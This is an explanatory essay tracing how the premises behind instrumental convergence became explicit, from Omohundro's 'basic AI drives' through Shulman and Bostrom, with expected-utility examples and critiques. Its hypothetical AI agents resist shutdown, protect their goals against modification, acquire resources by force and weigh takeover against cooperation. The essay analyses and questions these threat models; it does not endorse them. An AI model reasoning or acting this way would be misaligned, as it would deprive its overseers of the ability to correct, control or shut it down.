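# How the premises behind instrumental convergence became explicit, from 2008 to the 2020s

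## What instrumental convergence claims and what it has to assume

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and power. An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on goals, whether a person, a firm, or an artificial system that acts on its own. The claim comes up mostly in debates about advanced artificial intelligence, where people may not know a system's final goals. It is attractive because, if it is true, they can still expect the system to resist shutdown or gather resources. Stephen Omohundro argued for a version of the claim in 2008, and *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gave it its name and the wording that many later writers quote.

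### Final goals and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. Philosophers make the same distinction among values, and one way to find it is to keep asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need. Helping is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the answers stop at something that "just is" good, and everything before it gets its goodness from it.

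An agent's goals have the same structure, except that the final goal need not be admirable. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The same thing can also be a final goal, a means to one, or both. Most people want to stay alive for its own sake and for what they can do while alive, whereas the sand-counting machine might want to keep running only so that it can count more sand.

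Bostrom uses tax returns as an example of convergence. People file because failing to do so brings trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, whether that is raising children or touring with a band. Someone who knew nothing about a stranger's plans could still reasonably expect her to file. Bostrom chose the example because nobody would normally say she has a "drive" to file. Convergence concerns what agents have reason to do given their goals, and it doesn't require an inner urge.

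The idea behind instrumental convergence predates worries about AI. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds it in Kant. On one common reading, Kant argues that creatures with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever they are trying to do, and so have reason to want a world in which people help each other. Sharadin also finds the idea in John Rawls, whose theory of justice relies on "primary goods", the things a rational and reasonable person would want whatever her conception of a good life. Both philosophers used the idea to reach optimistic conclusions about cooperation. Writers on AI used the same form of argument to reach a much darker conclusion, because some of the means on their lists, above all resources, are things that one agent can take from another.

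### Expected utility

Means rarely guarantee their ends, so an account of which means an agent will choose needs some way of handling chance. The usual one is expected utility: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over outcomes. For an action A,

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is a number for how strongly the agent prefers o. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest total.

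The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with her hands free is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 for certain, while leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, her ranking of the outcomes and the chance of rain stay the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it.

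The umbrella would keep her dry in both versions, but the versions differ in how much she minds getting wet compared with carrying it. So knowing that a means works, and even knowing the order in which an agent ranks the outcomes, may not be enough to predict whether the agent will use it.

### Why a useful thing can go unpursued

A resource can likewise be useful for most goals without being worth pursuing for most goals. Suppose that having a resource raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 for nine of ten final goals and makes no difference for the tenth. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, expected utility equals the chance of success. The resource is then useful for most goals by any ordinary standard.

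But getting the resource takes time and effort, and perhaps some risk. If these take 0.1 off the chance of success that the resource would give, an agent with one of the nine goals has a 0.7 chance with the resource and 0.5 without it, so it does better to get it. If they take off 0.4, its chance with the resource is only 0.4, so it does better without it. The two options are equal when the reduction is 0.3, the same amount that the resource adds.

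| Cost of getting the resource | Chance of success after getting it, nine goals | Chance of success after getting it, tenth goal | Chance without it | Goals for which getting it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | nine (the tenth is a tie) |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | nine |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | none (the nine are ties) |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | none |

In every row, the resource helps with nine goals in ten once an agent has it, but the number of goals for which an agent would pursue it falls from nine to none.

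Taking a resource can lower an agent's chance of success even when the resource is free. Suppose taking it may provoke someone who would otherwise have left the agent alone, and who will then make success impossible. The agent's chance of success is 7/8 × 0.8 = 0.7 if the chance of that reaction is one in eight, and 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4 if it is one in two. These are the same two results as before, but they now depend entirely on how other agents respond.

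These calculations all compare getting the resource with going without it. Sharadin argues that such a comparison is always present, even when unstated, because an act promotes a goal only relative to some other act. If the agent could also borrow the resource for an afternoon, with a 0.75 chance of achieving its goal, it would do that instead of acquiring the resource outright, even though acquiring it, at 0.7, would still be better than going without.

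Philosophers of practical reason describe the gap in different terms, by distinguishing what one has a reason to do from what one ought to do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person ought to take a job in Alaska and could fly there, but the flight costs more than the job will pay. She presumably has some reason to fly, since flying would get her there, but the expense outweighs it. If an end will come about anyway, the agent may have no reason at all to take a further means to it, however easy. An agent's other concerns may also rule out a means. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* notes that one ought not to take the means to an end if doing so would be "wicked or crazy".

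Showing that something is useful for most goals establishes, at best, that most agents would have a reason to pursue it, and that reason could be weak or strong. Sharadin thinks that reasons to acquire extreme quantities of resources, if they exist, are probably very weak.

### Four kinds of premise

Even if many agents would find the same action useful, it takes further premises to conclude that they will take it. These premises are of four kinds: what the agent is like, what its goals are like, what its situation allows, and what burdens or reactions acting would bring. The bet on the stranger's tax return relies on all four. She has to know about the deadline and act on what she knows, want something that a penalty would disrupt, live somewhere with a tax office that notices, and find filing less of a burden than the trouble it averts. The bet feels safe because everyone can take these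 conditions for granted in most modern societies, but nobody can do so with unfamiliar kinds of agent.

**What the agent is like.** The agent must at least recognise that a means would help. Bostrom ties this to intelligence, arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to see the instrumental reasons it has. Formal treatments usually assume much more, namely that the agent maximises expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, grants that this is "undeniably a substantive assumption", but points out that it concerns how the agent chooses and leaves its final goals open, since a maximiser can rank outcomes in any order. He also assumes that the agent is certain its utilities will not change and that it will go on maximising later. An agent that expected to want something else next year would have less reason to save up for what it wants now.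 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but the theory faces serious challenges over unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. An intelligent agent could depart from it on any of these points.

**What its goals are like.** "Nine goals in ten" is a proportion of possible goals, not of agents. If nearly every builder gave its systems the tenth goal, a resource useful for the other nine would be useless to most systems. Tarsney gives "most" a meaning by imagining an agent whose goals are generated randomly, with no outcome favoured in advance, so that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives a set of goals exactly as likely as the original. This is a reasonable way to model ignorance about what an agent wants,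 but it is not evidence about which goals designers choose or training instils. Anyone with such evidence should use it instead.

How far into the future a goal extends also matters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's often-repeated line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" means that even a coffee-fetching machine has reason to survive. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that survival is useful to such a machine only until it has fetched the coffee. A machine with a goal that stretches over centuries would have reason to preserve itself for far longer. Only the second machine sounds dangerous, although both count as instances of convergence on survival.

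Whether a means is useful to an agent depends partly on the agent's situation. An umbrella is no use to someone already standing under a canopy, as Sharadin notes, or to someone whose umbrella is full of holes. Knowledge is another standard item on lists of convergent means, but Bostrom observes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need of its own. In the numerical example, the situation determines the figures of 0.5 and 0.8. They would be different for an agent that cannot reach the resource or has no technology for using it.

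**What acting costs or provokes.** Prices and rivals are part of the agent's situation, but I treat them separately because they are so easy to leave out. An argument can describe at length what more computing power would do for a machine without considering what the machine would have to do, or to whom, to get it. Tarsney thinks that most if not all real choices involve trade-offs, in which each action closes off something that another would have left open. A definition can also exclude costs. He quotes a warning from Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, that "Cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable", simply because of what "cost-free" means. If power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, then more power is worth having for any agent with any ends. Gallow complains that this result is uninteresting, since the agents people worry about would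 have to incur costs to gain power, and the definition leaves those costs out.

### Why it matters whether the premises are stated

A thesis with unstated premises cannot be tested. If an AI system passes up an easy chance to acquire more computing power, a defender of convergence can reply that the system was a poor planner, that its goal was too small to need the extra computing power, or that it expected somebody to notice. Any of these replies might be correct, but if nobody stated the premise beforehand, the defender can always find such a reply, and no behaviour would count against the thesis. Unstated premises also allow people to argue about different claims under one name. Bostrom's wording moves from means that would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals to means that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and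 power-seeking*, lists several later statements of the thesis that contain only the part about usefulness. Others fit the same pattern. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* refers to subgoals useful for almost any final goal, and Gallow refers to a wide range of ends with common means. Someone defending the claim that these means are useful can point to 0.8 against 0.5, and someone attacking the claim that agents are likely to pursue them can point to a cost of 0.4. Both calculations are correct, but they do not conflict because they address different claims.

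## Omohundro in 2008: rational agents that improve themselves

Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would in fact protect themselves and gather resources. He ran Self-Aware Systems, a Palo Alto company that was developing software meant to improve itself. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he derived four tendencies from self-improvement: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The best-known version of the argument is *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he called such tendencies "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom later objected to the word.

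In March 2008 Omohundro presented the paper in a ten-minute talk at the Memphis conference that published it, and he later approved a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess, which he chose because it sounds harmless. He said that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will break into other machines to copy itself, steal resources, and resist anyone who tries to turn it off.

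### From playing chess to rewriting code

Omohundro counts a system as intelligent if it pursues a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. He thinks such systems face the same pressures whether engineers build them from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. With this definition, he already assumes that the chess robot's actions reach beyond the chessboard and that it has some ability to predict their effects.

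A powerful enough robot can also change its own software and hardware. Omohundro thinks such changes are unusually valuable because their effects last. A better search algorithm, for example, helps in every later game, whereas a clever move helps in only one. The value of a change depends on how many games remain. Suppose the robot wins 50 games a day, and could win 60 a day if it first stopped playing for ten days to rewrite its code. If it will run for 1,000 days, the rewrite raises its total from 50,000 wins to 59,400. If it will run for only 40 days, the rewrite lowers its total from 2,000 to 1,800. Omohundro has long runs in mind, since he speaks of better performance "forever".

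If the robot accidentally altered its goal while rewriting itself, every later version would pursue the wrong goal. So it has reason to study its own design before changing it, and to make its goal clear. Its builders may have left the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, but the robot can foresee that its future versions will modify themselves too, and they can serve its present goal only if they can tell what that goal is. If it cares about both chess and checkers, it also has to settle how much each one counts. A utility function records the goals and their relative importance by giving every outcome a number.

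Omohundro thinks it is hopeless to try to stop the robot from modifying itself. Programmers could lock it out of its own machine code or give it a revulsion to changing itself, but it would look for a way around either obstacle. It might build another machine to run the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software and modify only that. This argument assumes that the robot can outwit whoever set the obstacle, and Omohundro limits the argument to systems that are "truly intelligent and powerful". He knew of no system that could fully redesign itself. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he said that at least five groups were working towards software that could model its own program, reasoning and hardware and change every part of itself.

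### Why the robot would become rational

Omohundro next argues that a self-improving robot will come to behave as an expected utility maximiser. He relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which later economists and statisticians extended to cases where nobody knows the objective probabilities. The original proofs start from axioms about rational preference. A machine with a complicated history might not obey any particular list of axioms, so Omohundro recast the argument in terms of what an agent loses by violating them. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) defines a "vulnerability" as something that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own perspective. This makes his argument a coherence argument, meaning an argument that an agent whose choices do not fit expected utility maximisation can be led into sure losses.

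His simplest example is a circular preference. Suppose the chess robot prefers being in Memphis to being in New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It starts in Chicago with $600 that it could spend on computing time. Each move costs $50, and the robot always thinks moving to a city it prefers is worth the price.

| Moves made | City | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chicago | $600 |
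| 1 | New York | $550 |
| 2 | Memphis | $500 |
| 3 | Chicago | $450 |
| 12 | Chicago | $0 |

The robot prefers each new city to the last, but after three moves it is back where it started with $150 less, and after twelve it can no longer buy any computing time. No utility function could describe these preferences, because it would have to satisfy U(Memphis) > U(New York) > U(Chicago) > U(Memphis), which would make U(Memphis) greater than itself. If the robot preferred Memphis to Chicago instead, utilities of 3 for Memphis, 2 for New York and 1 for Chicago would describe its preferences, and it would stop after two moves.

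Beliefs can cause losses too. Suppose the robot assigns a 0.6 chance to winning its next game and also to not winning it. A bookmaker offers it two tickets at $60 each, one paying $100 if it wins and the other paying $100 if it doesn't. Both prices look fair to the robot, so it buys both tickets for $120, collects $100 whatever happens, and loses $20. Omohundro considers cases with uncertain outcomes much more important than circular preferences, because most real decisions involve uncertainty. As he states the theorem, an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

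People and animals also have vulnerabilities, and other agents create pressure to lose them. A trader who accepts bad bets loses money to those who notice, and natural selection disfavours an animal whose rivals can exploit its behaviour. But Omohundro points out that markets and evolution only work against mistakes that competitors are currently exploiting. He remembers a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew into it for hours, every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, natural selection would have favoured birds that ignored them.

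A self-improving robot can examine its own design, find a circular preference, and remove it before anyone exploits it. Omohundro therefore expects self-improvement to remove more irrationality than either markets or evolution. He adds that the robot will have an incentive to make this repair if doing so is "not too expensive in terms of resources".

### What the robot protects and acquires

Once the robot has a utility function, it has reason to protect that function. If someone made it value checkers as well, it would play less chess, which is worse by its present standards. In Omohundro's more dramatic example, a malicious arsonist gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. Omohundro claims only that "almost all" systems will protect their utility functions, and he describes three exceptions in the Memphis talk.

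The first exception is a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for the time its stored utility function has the value zero. The agent can best satisfy it by changing the stored function. The second is that an agent short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. The third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, concerns threats. An agent might start to value revenge for its own sake, even when this harms the agent, and show this to its rivals. They would then have reason to believe that it will retaliate, and might leave it alone.

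Omohundro considers the first two unlikely in practice and the third more interesting. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes further cases, in which agents give up part of their goals under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might prefer partly changed goals to destruction. Whether a system protects its utility function can therefore depend on how strong its position is.

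It also matters what the utility function refers to. The robot might keep a count of its wins in a register, a small store of memory. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly and never play. A false count doesn't help if its goal is to win games in the world. Robots with these two final goals could behave identically as long as playing chess is the only way to raise the count.

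Self-protection follows from either kind of goal if the robot has to keep running to achieve it. Omohundro overstates this in the 2007 Summit talk, where he says that an agent gives the lowest possible utility to an outcome in which it dies. His example is a chess program whose utility is the total number of games it wins. If someone switched it off after 500 wins, that outcome would still have a utility of 500. Staying on is better only because the program could win more games, and it would risk destruction for a good enough chance of winning many more.

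Last, the robot has reason to acquire resources. It needs space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work) for anything it does, and more of them usually means more or better chess. Omohundro said in 2007: "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship." The robot also has reason to use what it has efficiently. If an extra unit of memory would add more wins than an extra unit of processing power, it should move resources from processing to memory until an extra unit of either would add the same number of wins. Its utility function gives no weight to anyone who gets hurt along the way.

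### What Omohundro states and what he leaves out

Omohundro says the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", meaning that designers can give a system other goals that outweigh a drive. He warns that the system will then do less well at everything else it values. Counteracting a drive completely is also hard. In 2012 he imagined giving the chess robot a strong dislike of coming within ten feet of a cash machine, to stop it from robbing people there. The robot would still seek money, so it might rob them from just outside the limit.

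He says less about the robot's situation. He assumes in the Memphis talk that the robot has somewhere to go, machines it can break into and actions that would get it more resources. A robot without these would have the same reasons to want computing power but no way to act on them. The phrase "sufficiently powerful" may cover this, but then it describes the robot's opportunities as well as its intelligence.

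In the talk, Omohundro also says little about opposition. Suppose the robot will win 100 more games if it stays on and none if its owner unplugs it, and there is a 0.5 chance that the owner will. If it does nothing, it can expect 50 wins. If it can block the switch but loses ten games by doing so, it can expect 90, so blocking is better. But if there is a 0.6 chance that its owner will notice and dismantle it, blocking gives only 0.4 × 90 = 36 expected wins, and leaving the switch alone is better. Omohundro had considered rivals in the 2007 Summit talk, where he suggested that a weak system could scramble its energy so that no other system could use it, giving stronger systems a reason to trade. By 2012 he expected agents to seek peace if they believed that they could not take each other over. So even on his account, an agent that wants resources may bargain for them when its rivals are strong.

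The Memphis talk also leaves out limits on goals. If the robot's only goal is to win 100 games by Friday, a spaceship is of little use to it. Omohundro had raised this point too in 2007, when he said designers could try giving systems goals with built-in limits on resource use. He thought such systems would still be under pressure to acquire more if they could. But if a limit is part of what the system values, exceeding it makes the outcome worse by the system's own standards, so it is unclear where the pressure would come from. Pressure would remain if the limit applied only to certain resources, or if the robot could get around it by having another machine use the resources.

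### What changes when computation is limited

No real machine can carry out the full calculation that the theorem describes. In 2012 Omohundro described an agent that receives a sensation and chooses an action at each of N time steps. To be fully rational, it has to consider every possible sequence of sensations and actions and choose the action with the highest expected utility. With S possible sensations and A possible actions, a straightforward calculation takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N operations. For ten sensations, ten actions and twenty time steps, that is 20 × 10²⁰ × 10²⁰, or 2 × 10⁴¹.

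His solution was to consider systems that are as rational as their limits allow. He imagined a fully rational "shaper" that chooses a design from a class of limited machines. Each design has one rule for updating the machine's internal state and another for choosing an action in that state. The shaper picks the pair of rules with the highest expected utility, according to its own utility function and beliefs.

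The best design for a machine depends on how much computation is available. With almost none, the machine does the same thing every time, which is enough if the reward is always at the left end of a line. With a little more, it can respond directly to what it senses. With more still, it can learn, for example, which of two levers gives more reward, and then model its surroundings and plan. With the most, it can reason about its own reasoning and finally redesign itself. A simple machine may be the better choice even when a smarter one is possible, because computation takes resources. Omohundro uses this to explain why insects persist alongside large-brained mammals.

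Omohundro claimed that the drives apply to limited systems almost as strongly as to fully rational ones, and pointed out that insects avoid predators without working out why. But insects do this because evolution selected for it. If a human engineer designs a simple chess robot and wants a working off switch, the best robot is one that lets her use it. The robot's drives then depend on what the engineer wants and how well she foresees its circumstances. Omohundro's original argument best fits the most capable systems, such as a robot that shapes its own successors to serve its own goal.

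### Do real systems have goals of this kind?

Early critics in online discussions objected that humans and existing programs are goal-directed only within limited contexts. Someone who wants to make dinner will not kill a neighbour for the ingredients, whereas Omohundro's chess robot puts unlimited effort into one goal. Defenders replied that the cook has other goals, including staying out of prison, and that a utility function can include them all. The critics answered that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A chess robot that lets its owner unplug it, for example, maximises one that ranks being unplugged at that moment above everything else. If the theory fits every possible action, it cannot be used to predict that the robot will resist being unplugged.

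One defender suggested applying the argument to the simplest goals first. This gives the theory some content again, because most simple goals don't include leaving the off switch alone. It also assumes that an agent's goal is simple, and the critics doubted that humans or other real agents have goals that simple.

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post from the European research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes a related objection about the chess program. Its designers define its goal relative to a search space, the set of possible moves and positions that it explores. A plan to steal computers is not a chess move, so more computing power will not lead the program to consider it. If the designers add actions outside the game, as when they teach chess to an armed drone, they should not be surprised by what it does, but they have then assumed the disputed point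 that the program can consider such actions.

This is a good objection to treating ordinary chess programs as examples, because making a program's search faster does not give the program a concept of an off switch. The objection is weaker against the robot in Omohundro's definition, which takes actions in the world and predicts their effects. His argument therefore needs a system with both a broad model of the world and a goal that applies to everything in that model, and playing better chess is not evidence that a system has either.

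### Does avoiding losses require maximising expected utility?

Even a system with broad goals might have no strong reason to become an expected utility maximiser. Omohundro's paper is one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014). In *AI prediction case study 5*, a version they posted online, they separate the claim that an AI could develop the drives Omohundro describes from the claim that it very likely would. They think he gives strong evidence that an AI could develop them, but that the stronger claim needs assumptions he does not defend.

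One of these premises is that the benefits of becoming rational outweigh the dangers. An expected utility maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function omits for the smallest gain in what the function includes. A robot that values elegant play but cannot say exactly what makes a game elegant might reasonably fear writing down a utility function, because its successors would discard whatever it left out. Omohundro argues that a robot has reason to make its goals clear before modifying itself, but if it can't do so accurately, the same concern for its goals gives it reason to wait.

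Armstrong and colleagues also observe that an agent that is exploitable in theory may lose very little in practice. People buy extended warranties, but they rarely fall for the same trick indefinitely. The chess robot might pay for one trip around the three cities, notice that it is $150 poorer, and refuse to go again. An expected utility maximiser would object to any avoidable loss, however small, but the robot is not one yet and need not do so. The pressure to become more rational is greatest where competitors are likely to find and exploit each weakness. Cooperating agents might even agree to remain somewhat irrational for the sake of the group.

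The post uses humans as a test case. If intelligent agents generally have these drives, many people should be trying to become more rational, but many are not. One commenter replied that people have short lives and that learning takes them a lot of time and effort, which might not be true of an AI. He also argued that someone who gives up some rationality for pleasure is no counterexample, since rationality is only a means and pleasure may be what she wants. This is a fair defence of the idea that rationality is useful. But if he is right, an agent may decline something useful when getting it requires too much effort or sacrifice, so it remains unclear how many agents would become fully rational.

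Circular travel may not even be a mistake. *Consistencies as meta preferences* gives the example of a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. She keeps returning to the same places, but for different reasons at different times. The essay also notes that one pound is not as good as another to a coin collector, contrary to the usual assumption. An observer can't judge a journey to be a waste just by watching the traveller move and pay, without knowing what she values.

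The theorem also requires the agent to be able to compare any two outcomes. Suppose the chess robot prefers 100 fast games to 99 fast games, but has no preference between ten long games and either of these. No utility function fits these preferences, because ten long games would need the same utility as both 100 fast games and 99, and 100 must have more utility than 99. The robot might swap 100 fast games for ten long ones, then swap those for 99 fast ones, and end up with one fast game fewer than it started with. It can avoid this loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up. It would then refuse the second swap, even though it still has no preference between the long games and the fast ones.

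A defender of the coherence argument can reply that the robot's choices still fit a utility function, because it now acts as if it ranked ten long games at least as high as 100 fast ones. That seems right for this one sequence of choices. But if the robot had started with the long games, the same rule could have led it to act on a different ranking. The utility function then describes the choices the robot happened to make, whereas Omohundro's argument requires a goal that the robot has in advance and has reason to protect.

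Armstrong and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the argument. Economists use supply and demand curves to describe simplified people, and Omohundro's model could describe simplified AI systems in the same way. A designer could then explain how her system differs from the model and whether that makes it safer.

Omohundro later defended the drives without the theorem. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argues that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no chess. He applies the same reasoning to resources, copies and better algorithms, with exceptions for "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off. The argument does not require self-modification or utility maximisation, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also left both out of his 2021 argument. But this shorter version shows only that the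 system has a reason to stay on, while the full argument was meant to show that it would act on that reason whenever it expected to gain more than it would lose.

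## Shulman and Bostrom, 2010 to 2014: a wide range of goals and situations

Carl Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) centers on a comparison between what a machine could gain by taking resources by force and what it could gain by working with people. The better the deal people offer, the less the machine gains from fighting. Shulman considered AI systems that might be able to defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. Such a system is less likely to win a conflict than the very powerful machines Omohundro had in mind, so it has less motive to start one.

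### When aggression beats cooperation

Let p be the chance that aggression succeeds, and let V, F and C be the utilities of victory, failure and cooperation. Aggression has the higher expected utility when

p × V + (1 − p) × F > C.

If victory is worth 1 and failure 0, this reduces to p > C. A system that values cooperation at 0.6 does better by fighting only if its chance of success is above 0.6. If the system is easily satisfied and values cooperation at 0.95, its chance of success must be above 0.95.

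| Chance that aggression succeeds | Better choice if cooperation is worth 0.6 | Better choice if cooperation is worth 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | cooperation | cooperation |
| 0.7 | aggression | cooperation |
| 0.9 | aggression | cooperation |
| 0.97 | aggression | aggression |

The choice also depends on the value of failure. Suppose people would respond to a failed attack by restarting the system with its goal intact, so that failure is worth 0.4. If cooperation is worth 0.6, aggression then has the higher expected value whenever its chance of success is above one in three, since 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6.

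Shulman suggested two ways to reduce the risk if nobody can build robustly safe systems. Developers could build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. They could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a system would gain from cooperation and from successful aggression.

Neither would help much with some goals. If a machine values paperclips in direct proportion to their number, and victory would give it a thousand times as many as any deal people would offer, cooperation is worth only 0.001 times as much as victory. A one in five hundred chance of success is enough to make aggression the better choice. Shulman's reassurance therefore depends on the premise that the machine's goal can be mostly satisfied by a share that people are willing to give up.

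In 2026, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applied similar reasoning to AI companies. One of its examples is a system that wants a high score from a grader. Developers could give it that score as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. If the score gives the system 0.99 of the maximum value it could get, takeover is attractive only when the chance of success exceeds 0.99 times the system's confidence that the developers will keep their word. At a confidence of 0.8, the threshold is about 0.79. The essay also warns that a system may have ambitious goals alongside its easily satisfied ones, and that satisfying the easy ones could leave the ambitious ones to determine its behavior.

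### Bostrom's sentence, clause by clause

Bostrom cited Shulman's paper in 2012, in a note on agents that change their own goals to enforce deals. But his best-known conclusions concern an agent too powerful to need deals, and he wanted a thesis that covered many kinds of agent.

Bostrom begins by claiming that "several instrumental values can be identified which are convergent". This commits him only to a short list of convergent means, so the claim could be true even if most useful things are useful for only a few goals.

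Bostrom calls instrumental values convergent in the sense that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal ...". The phrase best fits a goal that an agent either achieves or fails to achieve, such as proving a theorem. An agent never finishes maximising the number of paperclips, so for that goal the phrase has to mean something like raising the expected number. Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Philosophers have offered several, one of which is that promoting a goal means raising the probability that it is realized.

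The increase must hold "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". A lifeboat is not convergent in Bostrom's sense, because it helps with nearly any goal but only on a sinking ship. Nor is a violin, which is useful at home, in an orchestra pit and on a street corner, but only for goals that involve music.

In the same sentence, Bostrom then moves from usefulness to behaviour, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad calls the claim about usefulness goal realization and the claim about behaviour goal pursuit. Bostrom states the second claim more strongly elsewhere in the paper. Just before the formal statement, he writes of goals that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue. In the abstract, he drops "likely" and writes that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals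 "will pursue similar intermediary goals".

### What intelligence adds

Bostrom argues that agents will tend to pursue what is useful to their goals because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons and so to act on them. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so this premise is close to true by definition. It also explains why he writes mostly about superintelligence. A less intelligent agent might not realise that a spare generator would keep it running through a power cut, but a superintelligent one very probably would.

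A superintelligent agent would also notice the generator's price and whether the neighbours will complain about the noise. Better planning brings an agent's behaviour closer to what is best for its goal, all things considered, and sometimes that means leaving a useful thing alone. A poor planner may be more likely than a good one to buy a useful but overpriced resource. Bostrom's premise makes an agent more likely to recognise the reasons it has, but it doesn't make those reasons stronger.

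The premise also does not specify final goals, because Bostrom pairs convergence with what he calls the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He describes two other ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, people can predict that it will pursue that goal. If they copy a human brain, the copy may inherit human motives. Convergence is most useful for prediction when neither method is available. Even then, Bostrom thinks people could predict only that the agent would pursue certain means, not how, since it might use plans that no human would think of.

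### The five values and their conditions

Bostrom's list contains self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He attaches conditions to each.

An agent has reason to preserve itself if its final goal extends some way into the future and it will be able to do something for that goal later. A goal about the future isn't enough by itself, because a fish that releases thousands of eggs into the sea and swims away has already done all it will do for them. Bostrom claims only that agents would care about survival "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. Software may not need to preserve any particular machine or copy, since it can move or duplicate itself. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the case of two systems with the same goal, where the less capable one might destroy itself to leave the other in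 control.

Goal-content integrity means keeping one's final goals as they are, much as Omohundro's chess robot protects its utility function. Bostrom considers this more fundamental than survival for software, because a successor with the same goals can carry on the work. But he gives four kinds of reason for an agent to change its final goals anyway:

- **Social signalling.** Potential partners may be able to see the agent's goals and doubt that it will keep its side of a bargain. It could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let them check.
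- **Social preferences.** Other agents may care what its goals are, and it may want to satisfy or frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** It may want to become an agent that compassion motivates, much as some people want to become parents who love a child for its own sake.
- **Storage costs.** Like Omohundro, Bostrom allows that an agent might delete part of its utility function to save memory or processing.

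John Danaher, who discussed Bostrom's later book in a series of posts for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found the example of signalling odd. He thought that an agent would hide its real goals from its partners and pretend to have others. That would work if the partners could see only its behaviour, but Bostrom is considering cases in which they can verify the goals themselves. Danaher's other worry, which is harder to answer, is that Bostrom's arguments elsewhere treat final goals as stable and overwhelming, and these arguments are weaker if agents often have good reason to change their final goals.

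Bostrom's category of cognitive enhancement covers intelligence, rationality and knowledge. He disagrees with Omohundro's claim that self-improving agents will tend to remove their vulnerabilities. He accepts that a clever bookmaker can take money from an agent with inconsistent probabilities. But he argues that an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, has little to lose from some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. His version of convergence therefore does not need the coherence argument, although some of his examples still assume expected utility maximisation.

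Knowledge also has limited value. The walker in the earlier example faces a 0.6 chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her, and a dry walk without one is worth 10. Without a forecast, her best option is worth 5. With a perfect forecast, she would carry the umbrella only when rain was coming, for an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. The forecast is therefore worth 2 to her, and if getting it is more trouble than that, she does better without it. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Bostrom also mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

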